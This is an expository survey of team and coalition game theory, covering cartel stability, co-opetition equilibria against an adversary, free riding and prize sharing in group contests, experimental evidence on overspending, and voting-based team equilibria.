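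Suppose three identical firms with constant unit costs compete in a Cournot market, with profits scaled so that each earns 9 when all act alone. If two of them form a cartel, the pair earns 16 in total and the outsider also earns 16. If all three join, they earn 36 in total, or 12 each. The three-firm cartel is viable because a firm that left it would end up with 9 rather than the outsider's 16. The remaining pair would earn 8 each, less than the 9 they would get apart, so they would split up too.

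Pollution control can work the other way. Suppose three countries each choose an effort $z$, which benefits all three equally and costs the country making it $z^3/3$. If each acts alone, it chooses an effort of 1 and gets a payoff of 2.67. If all three cooperate, each raises its effort to $\sqrt{3}$ and gets 3.464. If one leaves and the other two keep cooperating, the pair get 2.89 each and the outsider gets 3.495, about 0.03 more than it got by cooperating. The pair would stay together, because they would get only 2.67 each if they split. Payments between the countries cannot keep all three together, because each can threaten to leave and their combined demands would exceed what cooperation produces. The predicted outcome is a pair and an outsider, although the total payoff would be higher if all three cooperated.

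A split that does little damage is thus a better threat than one that causes a complete collapse. A cartel can fail by a very small margin. In another Cournot example, with unit costs of 1, 3 and 5 and a price of 23 minus total output, the full cartel earns 121. The three firms could get 64, 36 and 21.78 by leaving, which adds up to 121.78, so the cartel fails. With costs of 2, 3 and 4 and a price of 10 minus total output, the cartel earns 16 and the amounts the firms could get by leaving add up to only 14.78, so it survives. With equal bargaining strengths, the firms receive 9, 4 and 3.

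Identical members may also have to accept unequal shares. Suppose a team of three earns 1, any two members earn 0.8 between them, and a lone member earns nothing. The core is empty because some pair can always outbid the team's offer. Vohra and Ray's solution still exists, since a pair that breaks away has to follow the same bargaining rule and would split its 0.8 evenly. If the team pays 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, no pair can give both its members more. An equal split would fail because any pair could give its members 0.4 each. Vohra and Ray prove a general result for cases in which a group's earnings do not depend on how the outsiders organise themselves. If members can transfer payoffs freely, their relative bargaining strengths are the same in every group, and the full team earns at least as much as any two separate groups combined, then the full team is viable and its plan is efficient. The cause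 of failed cooperation in the pollution example cannot arise in these cases.

One limit of the theory is that a breakaway group cannot join forces with players from other teams. Another is that, if a split could lead to several equilibria, each potential leaver may count on the one that suits them best, which makes threats stronger than they would be if leavers were cautious. Vohra and Ray regard this assumption as inessential, and it makes no difference in the market and pollution examples, where each division has a single equilibrium. It can matter in other games, such as the game of chicken below.

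### When nobody can enforce the plan

Agreements in Vohra and Ray's theory are binding, so members carry out the plans they accept. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, drops this assumption and asks which joint plans teammates would follow voluntarily when they face a common adversary. Zhang's motivation is the United Nations' 2030 Agenda, under which countries with different interests are supposed to work together. In 2023, for example, oil-producing countries opposed the phase-out of fossil fuels that most others supported.

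In the main example, a team of two faces an adversary with two actions, A and B. B is always better for the adversary, so it plays B. The teammates then play the game of chicken, in which each can dare or back down. The table lists the row player's payoff first, then the teammate's.

| | Teammate backs down | Teammate dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Back down** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

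If we treat the team as having a single aim and give each member the average of the two payoffs, backing down is better whatever the teammate does. It earns 6 instead of 4.5 if the teammate backs down, and 4.5 instead of 0 if the teammate dares. Both back down, and the team gets 12. But with the real payoffs, each member would rather dare if the other backs down, since 7 is more than 6. If one dares, the team's total drops to 9, and if both dare, it drops to 0.

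Zhang's alternative is the co-opetition equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action for the team at random and privately tells each member their own part. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the draw. The plan is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. The adversary's strategy is the best response to the team's probabilities.
2. No member can gain by doing something other than what the mediator recommends, given what the recommendation reveals about the teammates' instructions.

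In the game of chicken, the best such plan for the team has the mediator tell both members to back down half the time. The other half of the time, the mediator tells one member to dare and the other to back down, choosing each member to dare equally often. A member told to dare knows that the teammate is backing down, so daring earns 7 and backing down would earn 6. A member told to back down knows that the teammate is backing down with probability 2/3. Obeying earns $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{14}{3}$, and daring earns $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 7 = \tfrac{14}{3}$, so the member gains nothing by disobeying. The team's average total payoff is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 12 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 = \tfrac{21}{2}$.

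No plan that the members would follow does better. Let $p$ be the probability that the mediator tells both members to back down, and $q$ the probability that the mediator tells one particular member to back down and the other to dare. The member told to back down obeys only if $6p + 2q \ge 7p$, so $q$ must be at least $p/2$. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the two lopsided outcomes together need a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ cannot exceed 1/2. Without a mediator, the ordinary equilibria give the team 9 (one dares and the other backs down) or 28/3 (each dares a third of the time).

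Zhang defines the "price of ignoring heterogeneity" as what a team loses when a modeller overlooks its members' differences. It is the team's best payoff in a co-opetition equilibrium minus its payoff when it follows the single-aim plan and everyone with a reason to deviate does so at once. In chicken, this loss is $21/2 - 0 = 21/2$. Zhang then raises the payoffs to $m$ for a lone darer, $m-5$ for the teammate and $m-1$ each if both back down, and the loss grows without limit as $m$ increases. The single-aim plan is unstable, but the gain from daring remains 1, and the loss comes almost entirely from the pessimistic assumption that both teammates deviate at once and crash. If only one deviated, the team would lose just 3 of the $2m-2$ it expected.

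The mediator advises only the team, whereas in the older concept of correlated equilibrium a mediator advises every player. Zhang shows the danger of assuming that an adversary will follow advice. Suppose one team member plays chicken against the adversary, and a mediator advises both using the probabilities above. If both obey, each averages $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 7 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 5.25$. If the adversary ignores the advice and always dares, it still averages 5.25, because the team member backs down three times out of four, but the team member's average falls to 1.5. The adversary loses nothing by disobeying, so the team should not rely on its obedience.

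#### How hard is it to find one?

A co-opetition equilibrium always exists in a finite game, since every Nash equilibrium gives one, but finding one is harder. Without an adversary, a linear program can find a plan that the members would follow. With an adversary, a member's incentives depend on the team's probabilities multiplied by the adversary's, and both are unknown, so the problem is no longer linear.

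Zhang proves that finding a co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in it. Zhang takes any two-player game, makes one player the adversary and gives the other a dummy teammate, who has only one action and a payoff that makes all the payoffs add up to zero. The co-opetition equilibria of the new game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original, so a fast method for finding co-opetition equilibria would also find Nash equilibria of two-player games.

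Finding the equilibrium that is best for the team is NP-hard, or at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In the proof, Zhang turns a formula into a game that always has an equilibrium where the adversary's payoff is 2, and has another where it is 1 only if the formula can be true. The game is zero-sum, so the best equilibrium for the team is the one with the lowest payoff for the adversary, and finding it shows whether the formula can be true.

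The difficulty disappears if every member's interests align with the team's. Zhang's condition is that whenever a member switches actions, the change in the team's total is a fixed positive multiple of the change in that member's payoff. The multiple may differ between members, as when three teammates share their winnings 50:30:20. In a zero-sum game that meets this condition, the team can act as a single player, and a linear program finds its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. The two sides can also take their strategies from different best equilibria and still be in equilibrium, as in a two-player zero-sum game. Chicken fails the condition because a member who dares against a teammate who backs down gains 1 but lowers the team's total by 3.

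*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) gives a similar condition for a single team without an adversary. If each member's change in cost always matches the change in the team's cost, and the team's cost is smooth and convex, any Nash equilibrium among the members is also the best plan for the team. Designers of bonus schemes or software agents can try to build in this alignment, but countries negotiating over fossil fuels cannot.

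Several real conflicts fit Zhang's model reasonably well, such as separate police forces guarding a port, or firms that join against a new entrant. The United Nations example fits less well, because its adversaries are poverty and climate change, which do not choose strategies. When there are several teams whose members have conflicting interests, an equilibrium may not exist if each team must also play its best response as a team. That response can clash with what individual members want. Zhang leaves open which concept is right for that case.

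### Four answers for one team

All the concepts in this section apply to the two teammates in the game of chicken, with the adversary playing B. For simplicity, the first two rows of the table include only plans without randomisation.

| Concept | Why members keep to the plan | Prediction for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Noninferior Nash strategy | They obey by assumption | Both back down (total 12), or one dares and the other backs down (total 9) |
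| Hybrid solution | A member who leaves cannot be sure of doing better | The same three outcomes |
| Nash-in-Nash equilibrium | A binding agreement that nobody would rather leave | The team breaks up, and the members play a Nash equilibrium alone (total 9 or 28/3) |
| Co-opetition equilibrium | Following the recommendation pays | A range of plans, of which the best averages 21/2 |

Efficiency rules out only the crash. A leader who cared equally about both members would have both back down, and one who favoured a particular member strongly enough would let that member dare. The hybrid solution allows the same three outcomes because each gives both members at least 2, the most a member acting alone can guarantee, by backing down. It keeps the plan in which both back down, even though either could get 7 by daring while the other backs down, because a member who abandons the plan must allow for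 the teammate daring too.

Under Vohra and Ray's rule, a member who leaves may expect the most favourable equilibrium, in which they dare and the other backs down. Both members can therefore threaten to leave for 7, so keeping them both would take 14, but the team can get at most 12. If leavers instead expected the equilibrium in which each dares a third of the time, they would get only 14/3. The team would then hold together, and both would back down under the bargaining rule, since $6 \times 6$ is more than $7 \times 2$. The prediction thus depends on what the members believe would happen after a split.

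Zhang's concept allows some wasteful plans, including the equilibrium without a mediator in which both members sometimes dare and crash. Even the best plan it allows falls short of the 12 that the team could reach if its members could commit. A fine of more than 1 for daring, like the one in the neighbours' contract over the ditch, would let the team reach 12, and the pair should be willing to pay up to 1.5 in total for someone to enforce it.

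## Free riding inside a team that competes

In the game of chicken, a member who broke the team's plan risked a crash. In most conflicts, members can let their team down less noticeably, by doing a little less and still sharing in the result. Economists call this free riding. They study it with contests in which teams can't recover their effort if they lose, and the prize goes to a whole team. Lobbying is a common example, because every firm in an industry gains from a tariff, including those that paid nothing towards the campaign.

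### Two teams of three

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the total efforts of two teams, measured in money. Team 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{X_1}{X_1 + X_2},$$

so each unit of effort works like a lottery ticket. Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to describe lobbying. The prize is worth $v$ to every member of the winning team, and members pay for their own effort.

Suppose each team has three members and $v = 100$. A member of team 1 who adds a unit of effort pays 1 and raises the team's chance of winning by about $X_2/(X_1+X_2)^2$. A selfish member therefore stops when

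$$\frac{100\, X_2}{(X_1 + X_2)^2} = 1.$$

The teams are identical, so each spends the same total $X$, and the condition becomes $100/(4X) = 1$. Each team spends 25 and wins half the time. A member who pays a third of the 25 expects a payoff of $50 - 8.3 = 41.7$.

When a team's members cooperate, they count the gain to all three of them, so 300 replaces 100 in the condition. If both teams cooperate, each team spends 75, or 25 per member, and each member's expected payoff is $50 - 25 = 25$.

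If only team 1 cooperates, its condition is $300 X_2/(X_1+X_2)^2 = 1$, and the selfish members of team 2 follow $100 X_1/(X_1+X_2)^2 = 1$. Together, these give $X_1 = 3X_2$, so team 1 spends 56.25 and team 2 spends 18.75. Team 1 wins three times out of four, so its members expect $75 - 18.75 = 56.25$ each, while team 2's members expect $25 - 6.25 = 18.75$ each.

| A member's expected payoff | Other team selfish | Other team cooperates |
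|---|---|---|
| **Own team selfish** | 41.7 | 18.75 |
| **Own team cooperates** | 56.25 | 25 |

Each team does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Its members expect 56.25 instead of 41.7 in the first column, and 25 instead of 18.75 in the second. But if both teams cooperate, everyone expects 25, less than the 41.7 they would expect if neither did. Like the neighbours at the drainage ditch, the teams cancel out each other's extra effort. Each still wins half the time, but together they spend 150 instead of 50. The same is true for teams of any size $n$ above one. The payoffs are then $v\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4n}\right)$ and $v\,\tfrac{n}{(n+1)^2}$ in the first row of the table, and $v\,\tfrac{n^2}{(n+1)^2}$ and $\tfrac{v}{4}$ in the second.

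The result depends on effort being pure waste. If two research groups race for a patent, outsiders may benefit from the extra work, in which case free riding harms them as well as the team.

A team gains in this contest when it is the only one to cooperate, whereas the cooperating pair of firms in the Cournot market lost because its rivals expanded in response. In the contest, the cooperating team spends more and the other team cuts its effort from 25 to 18.75. If the other team had stayed at 25, the cooperating members would have expected only about 50.6 each.

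A team still has to get its members to contribute. Suppose everyone on both teams is contributing, and then one member of team 1 stops. The team's effort falls from 75 to 50, and its chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 2/5. The free rider's expected payoff rises from 25 to 40, while each teammate's falls from 25 to 15.

If the teams meet repeatedly, a team can deter free riding by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone shirks. A free rider then gains 15 once but afterwards expects 18.75 a round instead of 25, provided the other team keeps cooperating. The threat works if members value each round at least 71% as much as the one before. It fails if the other team also stops cooperating, because everyone then goes back to expecting 41.7 a round, which leaves the free rider better off than before. Cheikbossian's *The Collective Action Problem* (2009) analysed repeated contests between two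 teams of different sizes and concluded that the larger team is as effective as the smaller one.

### Which members do the work

The selfish condition fixes only the team's total. Three members could each contribute about 8.3, or one could contribute all 25 and the others nothing. Either division is an equilibrium, because no member wants to change the total.

When members value the prize differently, only those who value it most contribute, as Baik showed in *Effort levels in contests* (1993). Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one member and 80 to each of the other two. At the total team effort where the first member stops, another unit of effort would bring each of the others a gain of only 0.8, so they contribute nothing. The first member expects $50 - 25 = 25$, and the free riders expect 40 each. The economist Mancur Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small.

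These results assume that teammates' efforts add up. In some teams only the highest effort counts, as when several laboratories in an alliance look for the same cure. Any effort by a second member is then wasted, so one member contributes 25 and the others contribute nothing. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta found equilibria in which the member who values the prize most contributes nothing and a teammate contributes instead.

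In other teams, the lowest effort determines the team's performance, as when several crews each hold a stretch of a flood wall. A member who does less than the others lowers the whole team's performance, and one who does more achieves nothing. This removes free riding but creates a coordination problem. In the example, any common level of effort from 0 to 25 per member is an equilibrium, because nobody can raise the team's performance alone. If both teams settle on 25 per member, neither could do better even if its three members changed their efforts together.

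### Dividing the prize

Many prizes are sums of money, which a team can divide in a way that rewards effort. Suppose the winning team gets 300. An equal split gives each member 100, as in the example above, so the members' incentives are unchanged. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied how the rules that groups use to share a prize affect the amount they spend on winning it. He considered rules that divide part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to effort. If $\delta$ is the part divided by effort, a member who contributes $x$ expects

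$$100(1-\delta)\frac{X_1}{X_1+X_2} + 300\,\delta\,\frac{x}{X_1+X_2} - x.$$

The second term comes from multiplying the team's chance of winning, $X_1/(X_1+X_2)$, by the member's share of the effort, $x/X_1$. The team's total cancels, so for this part of the prize each member competes against everyone, including teammates. For two identical teams, setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives a total effort of

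$$X = 25 + 100\,\delta$$

per team. If the teams divide the prize equally, each spends 25. If they divide half of it by effort, each spends 75, the amount that fully cooperating teams would spend. If they divide all of it by effort, each spends 125, and a member expects only 8.3.

*Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* (Nitzan and Ueda, 2010) distinguishes between maximising a team's chance of winning and maximising its members' welfare. In its model, each team's leader aims to maximise the members' welfare and chooses a rule for sharing the prize that the other teams can't see. If the prize is money and members value each unit of it equally, the leader shares out a fraction of the prize according to effort, and that fraction equals the team's chance of losing. For two equal teams the fraction is half, and selfish members then put in as much effort as a cooperating team would. A team with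 a poor chance of winning rewards effort more heavily to make up for its disadvantage.

When rivals can see the sharing rule, a leader can use generous rewards for effort to discourage the other team. In the example, team 1's chance of winning becomes $\tfrac12 + \delta_1 - \delta_2$, and each leader gains by raising their own $\delta$ until it reaches 1. Both teams end up spending 125. *Prize-sharing rules in collective rent-seeking* (Flamand and Troumpounis, 2015) surveys models with visible rules and models with hidden ones. Nitzan and Ueda prefer hidden rules because a team can secretly change what it has announced.

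Rewards for individual effort can also discourage teammates from helping one another. In *Multilayered Tournaments* (Ishida, 2013), workers compete for a prize within their team while the teams compete with each other. Each worker divides their effort between their own task and helping teammates. The best performer in the winning team receives the largest reward, the other members of that team receive a smaller one, and the losing teams receive nothing.

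A larger reward gap between a team's best performer and the rest makes members work harder on their own tasks but help each other less. The team's total effort can fall as a result, and the best gap may be zero. Rewarding the winning team as a whole is always worthwhile despite free riding, because it encourages members both to work on their own tasks and to help each other. The two incentives work best together, so the best gap within a team is smaller when the reward for beating other teams is smaller.

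### Large teams and small ones

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are worse at pursuing their common interests than small ones, because each member has less influence on the result and, if the prize is divisible, receives a smaller share. This became known as the group-size paradox.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found that Olson's claim depends on the cost of effort. They assume that each additional unit of effort costs a member more than the last. A larger team can then do the same work at a lower total cost, because each member does less of it. The key quantity is $\alpha$, the percentage by which the cost of another unit of effort rises when a member's effort rises by 1%. It is 0 if each unit costs the same, 1 if the total cost grows with the square of effort, and 2 if it grows with the cube.

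The table shows how often a team of six beats a team of three when all members are selfish. In the first column, the winners split a fixed sum equally. In the second, the prize is worth the same to each winner regardless of team size, as with a law that all of them want.

| Cost of effort | Prize divided equally | Prize enjoyed by all |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to effort ($\alpha = 0$) | 33% | 50% |
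| Square of effort ($\alpha = 1$) | 50% | 59% |
| Cube of effort ($\alpha = 2$) | 56% | 61% |

Olson's prediction holds only in the top left cell. Esteban and Ray also consider prizes that are partly divisible and partly enjoyed by all. If $\theta$ is the fraction of a smaller-team member's benefit that does not shrink as the team grows, the larger team wins more often whenever $\alpha + \theta$ is greater than 1. Nitzan and Ueda found that if each team also chooses how to share the divisible part, the larger team wins more often unless the prize is wholly divisible.

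Members of a larger team are not necessarily better off, even if their team wins more often. Esteban and Ray proved that when the prize is wholly divisible, members of larger teams always have lower expected payoffs than members of smaller teams, because their smaller shares outweigh any advantage of size. When every member enjoys the prize in full, they have higher expected payoffs than members of smaller teams.

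The theory also predicts that lobbying campaigns by people with little money will be large, because they contribute time, and each additional hour is harder to give up. Rich groups can hire lobbyists at a steady price, so their campaigns should be small and narrow. Esteban and Ray contrast campaigns for public job training with campaigns for tariffs, but do not test the prediction with data.

### When selfish members reach the team's best plan anyway

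Dividing half the prize by effort worked because it made each member's private incentive match the team's. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* gives an exact test for a single team without rivals. It covers teams whose total cost is convex and whose members each choose a number between two limits. Every Nash equilibrium among the members is also the best plan for the team if and only if, at each equilibrium, one of two things holds for each member:

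1. A small change in the member's choice would not affect the team's cost, to a first approximation.
2. The member is at a limit, and both the private cost and the team's cost would rise if the member moved away from it.

With the rivals' effort fixed, each team faces a public-goods problem. When a team of three splits the prize equally, selfish members stop adding effort at the point where one more unit costs the contributor 1 and brings them 1. That unit would also bring 1 to each of the two teammates, for a net team gain of 2, so members put in less effort than would be best for the team.

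Now suppose that each member has only 8 to spend. If everyone spends it all, each team's total is 24, and another unit would still be worth 1.04 to the member who paid for it. Selfish members therefore spend everything. A cooperating team would do the same, so the equilibrium meets the second condition. In such a case, the prediction is the same whether or not the members cooperate.

When the test fails, the distance between the equilibrium and the team's best plan is at most

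$$\frac{\xi}{\kappa},$$

where $\xi$ bounds the mismatch between private and team incentives and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the team's cost curves upward around its minimum. For example, suppose that a decision $u$ costs the team $u^2 - 4u$, which is lowest at 2, but costs the person who makes it $u^2 - 2u$, which is lowest at 1. The marginal costs differ by 2 everywhere and the team's marginal cost rises by 2 per unit, so the bound is $2/2 = 1$. This is exactly the distance between the two choices.

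Even if all members judge costs as the team does, $\xi$ is not generally zero, because each member ignores the costs they impose on teammates. The bound includes a term that adds up these ignored costs, so it tends to be looser for large teams. A mediator can reduce the mismatch by adjusting the members' incentives. The paper's method first learns from past behaviour how members respond and then searches for better incentives, so the mediator need not know the members' costs in advance.

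### What people do in experiments

In the late 1980s, the psychologists Amnon Rapoport and Gary Bornstein ran some of the first controlled contests between groups. In their intergroup dilemmas, each member decided whether to contribute everything or nothing towards beating the other group. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews these experiments and the many that followed.

Bornstein also studied the question in a 1993 field experiment with Ido Erev and Roni Galili. They hired people to pick oranges and paid them in one of three ways: for what they picked themselves, with an equal share of their group's earnings, or with a bonus for the group that picked more. Output was 35% higher when the groups competed. It tended to rise over time in that condition and to fall in the other two.

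It is hard to say what selfish people would have done in an orange grove, because nobody knows how burdensome each picker found the work. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by having participants spend money instead of effort. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, had groups of four compete in the lottery contest described above. They also ran contests involving individuals, and versions in which group members could punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. In theory, neither change should affect a side's total spending, because group size does not appear in the selfish condition and selfish members would never pay to punish someone for a decision that is already final.

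Groups spent much more than individuals, and both spent more than predicted. Spending was higher still when group members could punish each other. According to Sheremeta, groups of four spent up to five times the predicted amount in this and a similar experiment, and up to nine times when members could punish free riders.

Cooperation within groups cannot explain the highest of these figures. If the prize is worth 100 to each of four members, a group of selfish members spends 25, while two groups that cooperate internally spend 100 each, four times as much. A group that maximised its members' total payoff would never spend more than 100, whatever its rival did. If both groups spent nine times the selfish prediction, each member would pay 56 for an even chance of winning 100, and would do better if neither group competed.

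Other experiments support the pattern in the table of payoffs for teams of three. Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen (2011) found that groups whose members could punish each other did better than groups without that option, as the one-sided case predicts. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang found that members who could talk among themselves cooperated better and competed harder, which lowered earnings on both sides. When groups could choose whether to communicate, they kept choosing to do so.

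Laboratory experiments also support many of the theory's other predictions, at least in direction. Three studies found that people contribute more when the group divides the prize by effort than when it divides it equally. In an experiment by Sheremeta, each group had one strong member, who valued the prize more than the other two. Groups spent the most when their performance was the sum of their members' efforts, and free riding was rarest when performance depended on the lowest effort. When it depended on the highest effort, the strong members contributed most of the effort. Strong members sometimes earned less than weak ones, as Baik's result suggests.

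The group-size paradox is the main exception. Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy (2010) had groups of three compete against groups of five. When winners shared the prize equally, theory predicted that members of the small groups would contribute 7.8 each and members of the large groups 2.8, so the small group would win about 63% of the time. When winners divided the prize by effort, theory predicted that all members would contribute 32.8 and the larger group would win more often. In fact, the larger group was more likely to win under both rules. Rapoport and Bornstein (1989) also found that the larger group was more likely to win when contributions were all-or-nothing, although its members contributed less on average.

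### Why people spend so much

One explanation is that people overspend in any contest. Across 30 experiments with individual contestants, the median amount spent was 72% above the prediction. Participants may enjoy winning for its own sake, want to finish ahead of others, or simply make mistakes. But this does not explain why groups exceed the prediction by more than individuals do.

A second explanation is that people are generous to their teammates. In laboratory games without a rival group, participants also tend to contribute more to a common fund than selfish players would. If members of a group of four cared about their teammates as much as themselves and valued winning at 72% more than the prize money, their group would spend about 6.9 times the selfish prediction. By this rough calculation, generosity and a taste for winning could together explain the fivefold overspending without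 any hostility towards the other group, but not the ninefold overspending under punishment.

The third explanation, parochial altruism, combines kindness to one's own group with hostility to outsiders. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured participants' general willingness to cooperate in one part of an experiment and their behaviour in a group conflict in another. They concluded that parochial altruism was the motive and that their design ruled out the alternatives. Other studies offer less support for the role of hostility. When Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) let members choose between a fund that only helped their own group and one that also hurt the other group, most contributors preferred the harmless fund. Sheremeta notes that studies usually find altruism within groups but less often hostility between them, and he regards the question as unsettled.

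In *Contests Within and Between Groups* (2023), teammates compete with each other before they jointly face a rival group. Theory predicts that if the contest between the groups is biased, members of the favoured group will compete harder with each other, and the experiment broadly supported such predictions. However, the losers of the internal contest then exceeded their predicted contributions to the group by a larger proportion than the winners did. In another laboratory contest, participants overspent even when the group gave the smallest shares to the members who contributed most. Sylwestrzak's *Overbidding in contests* (2025) still describes overspending as widespread.

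Experimenters have found some ways to reduce the waste from conflict between groups. Letting the two groups talk to each other can make a contest less intense or end it. Tan and Bolle (2007) ranked groups against each other without offering a prize, and members still contributed more to their own group. Because the groups had nothing to fight over, the extra cooperation was not wasted.

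## Teams that decide by vote or discussion

Team members who share a payoff and have no private effort to hold back have no reason to free ride, but they still have to settle on one action and may disagree about which is best. Cabinet ministers, for example, may all want to avoid both war and humiliation but differ about whether the other side is bluffing. The team's action then depends on how it turns its members' opinions into a decision.

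### Shared payoffs, private estimates

Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2022), in *Games Played by Teams of Players*, assume that all the members of a team receive the same payoff but estimate it differently. If action $k$ would give each member $U_k$ on average, given what the other teams do, member $i$ sees

$$\hat U_{ik} = U_k + \varepsilon_{ik},$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_{ik}$ are independent and average zero. They can stand for misjudgments or for private leanings, such as a dislike of backing down.

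A collective choice rule turns the members' estimates into one action, for example by majority vote, by averaging the estimates, or by letting one member decide. Because the errors in the estimates are random, the team's action is random too, and to an outsider the team seems to play a mixed strategy.

The probabilities with which each team takes each action determine the true average payoffs, which determine how likely each member is to favour each action. The teams' choice rules then turn the members' opinions into new action probabilities. If these equal the original probabilities, they are a team equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one team equilibrium, by the same fixed-point theorem that Nash used.

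Members are therefore right about the other teams on average. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a team sometimes takes the worse action, but does so less often when the mistake would reduce its payoff more.

### A prisoner's dilemma decided by majority

Zeidel presents the theory in the dissertation *Essays in Behavioral Economics* (2023) and works through a game with the same structure as the drainage ditch. If both teams cooperate, every member gets 5, and if both defect, every member gets 3. If only one team defects, its members get 10 and the others get 1. Defecting therefore earns each member 5 more if the other team cooperates and 2 more if it defects. If the other team defects with probability $\alpha$, the average gain is $5 - 3\alpha$.

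Zeidel chooses the errors so that a member votes to defect with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(5 - 3\alpha)}}.$$

In a team of three that decides by majority, at least two members must vote to defect, which happens with probability

$$\alpha = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Both teams are alike, so the same $\alpha$ appears in both equations. Solving them together gives $p = 0.69$ and $\alpha = 0.77$. The same calculation gives the following results for other sizes.

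| Members in each team | Chance that a member votes to defect | Chance that the team defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 69% | 77% |
| 5 | 68% | 81% |
| Very many | close to 65% | close to 100% |

A majority vote cancels out individual errors, so a team is more likely to choose the better action than each member is to vote for it. But as the other team defects more, the gain from defecting shrinks towards 2, and more members vote in error. In this game the cancelling of errors has the larger effect, so large teams approach the Nash equilibrium, in which both teams always defect.

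As teams grow, one team's play can move away from equilibrium before it moves closer. Suppose team A gains 1 by defecting whatever team B does. Team B gains 1 by defecting if A defects, but loses 8 by defecting if A cooperates. Both teams defect in the only Nash equilibrium, but B should defect only if A does so more than eight times out of nine. With one member each, A defects 57% of the time and B 30%. With three members each, A defects 61% of the time, which is still too rarely for B to gain by defecting, and B judges this better than before, so it defects only 24% of the time. B becomes more likely to defect than to cooperate only when the teams have about 65 members.

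### When large teams reach equilibrium

Kim and colleagues proved that if every team uses the same kind of points system and all the teams keep growing, any combination of strategies that their team equilibria approach is a Nash equilibrium. In a points system, such as plurality voting, each member's ranking gives points to the actions, every member's ranking counts equally, and the action with the most points wins. If one action were worse than another by a fixed margin, the better one would earn more points on average. In a large enough team, the better action would almost surely score higher, so the team would almost never choose the worse one.

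If the Nash equilibrium is mixed, the actions are equally good, and members' votes approach an even split. The team may still choose one action much more often than another, because a majority vote magnifies small leanings. If each member of a team of 101 independently votes for an action with probability 55%, the team chooses it about 84% of the time.

A voting rule that favours one action can keep even very large teams away from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose a team in the prisoner's dilemma defects only if at least two thirds of its members vote to. If large teams almost always defected, the gain from defecting would be close to 2 and about 65% of members would vote for it, just short of the two thirds needed. If the teams almost always cooperated, the gain would be close to 5 and about 82% would vote to defect, which is more than enough. When both teams behave alike, the share of votes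 for defecting therefore settles at two thirds, and each team defects about 90% of the time, however large it is. There are also equilibria between such teams in which one nearly always defects and the other nearly always cooperates.

Letting one member decide has a similar effect, because nobody else's judgment offsets that member's errors. In this example, a single decision-maker still cooperates about 35% of the time against a very large team that votes by majority and nearly always defects.

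### Bluffing in a crisis

In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) tested the theory with a game of threats. A coin toss makes the first mover strong or weak, and only the first mover learns which. It can concede, losing $a$ to the second mover, or escalate. If it escalates, the second mover can concede, losing $a$, or fight. In a fight, a strong first mover gains $a+s$ and the second mover loses $a+r$. If the first mover is weak, it loses $a+s$ and the second mover gains $a+r$.

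A strong first mover should always escalate, while a weak one must decide whether to bluff. The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best response given its beliefs. The second mover infers the chance of facing a strong opponent from how often each type escalates. Each side must leave the other indifferent between its options, so a weak first mover escalates with probability $r/(2a+r)$ and the second mover fights with probability $2a/(2a+s)$.

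Suppose $a = 4$, $s = 16$ and $r = 4$, so both probabilities are one third. If the second mover fights a third of the time, a weak first mover who bluffs loses $\tfrac13 \times 20 - \tfrac23 \times 4 = 4$ on average, the same as by conceding. If weak first movers escalate a third of the time, three out of four escalations come from strong ones, so a second mover who fights loses $\tfrac34 \times 8 - \tfrac14 \times 8 = 4$ on average, also the same as by conceding.

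The experiment had 334 participants. In some sessions individuals played each other. In others, teams of five voted without discussion, either by majority rule or by a unanimity rule under which the team escalated or fought unless all five members voted to concede. Teammates received the same payoff. Participants played ten rounds of each of four versions of the game, with new teammates and opponents every round.

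| Payoffs ($a$, $s$, $r$) | Decision | Standard prediction | Individuals | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | Weak first mover escalates | 20% | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| | Second mover fights | 80% | 72% | 77% | 100% |
| 4, 16, 4 | Weak first mover escalates | 33% | 32% | 13% | 32% |
| | Second mover fights | 33% | 59% | 42% | 92% |
| 3, 15, 15 | Weak first mover escalates | 71% | 39% | 24% | 49% |
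| | Second mover fights | 29% | 34% | 19% | 55% |
| 4, 4, 16 | Weak first mover escalates | 67% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| | Second mover fights | 67% | 39% | 46% | 85% |

Strong first movers behaved as expected. Teams always escalated, and individuals did so about 97% of the time. In the other decisions, the standard prediction was off by an average of 19 percentage points for both individuals and majority teams, and 23 for unanimity teams. It fitted the data worse than assuming that everyone chose at random with even odds.

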